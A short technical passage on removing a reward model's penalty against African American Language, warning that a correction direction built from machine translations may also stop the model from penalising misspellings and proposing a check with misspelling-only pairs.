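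The same problem arises when a developer tries to stop a reward model from penalising African American Language. Automatic translations may contain misspellings, so a direction built from them could stop the model from penalising misspellings as well as the dialect's grammar. The developer can check for this by testing whether the corrected model still gives the correctly spelled version a higher score in a separate set of pairs that differ only in obvious misspellings.
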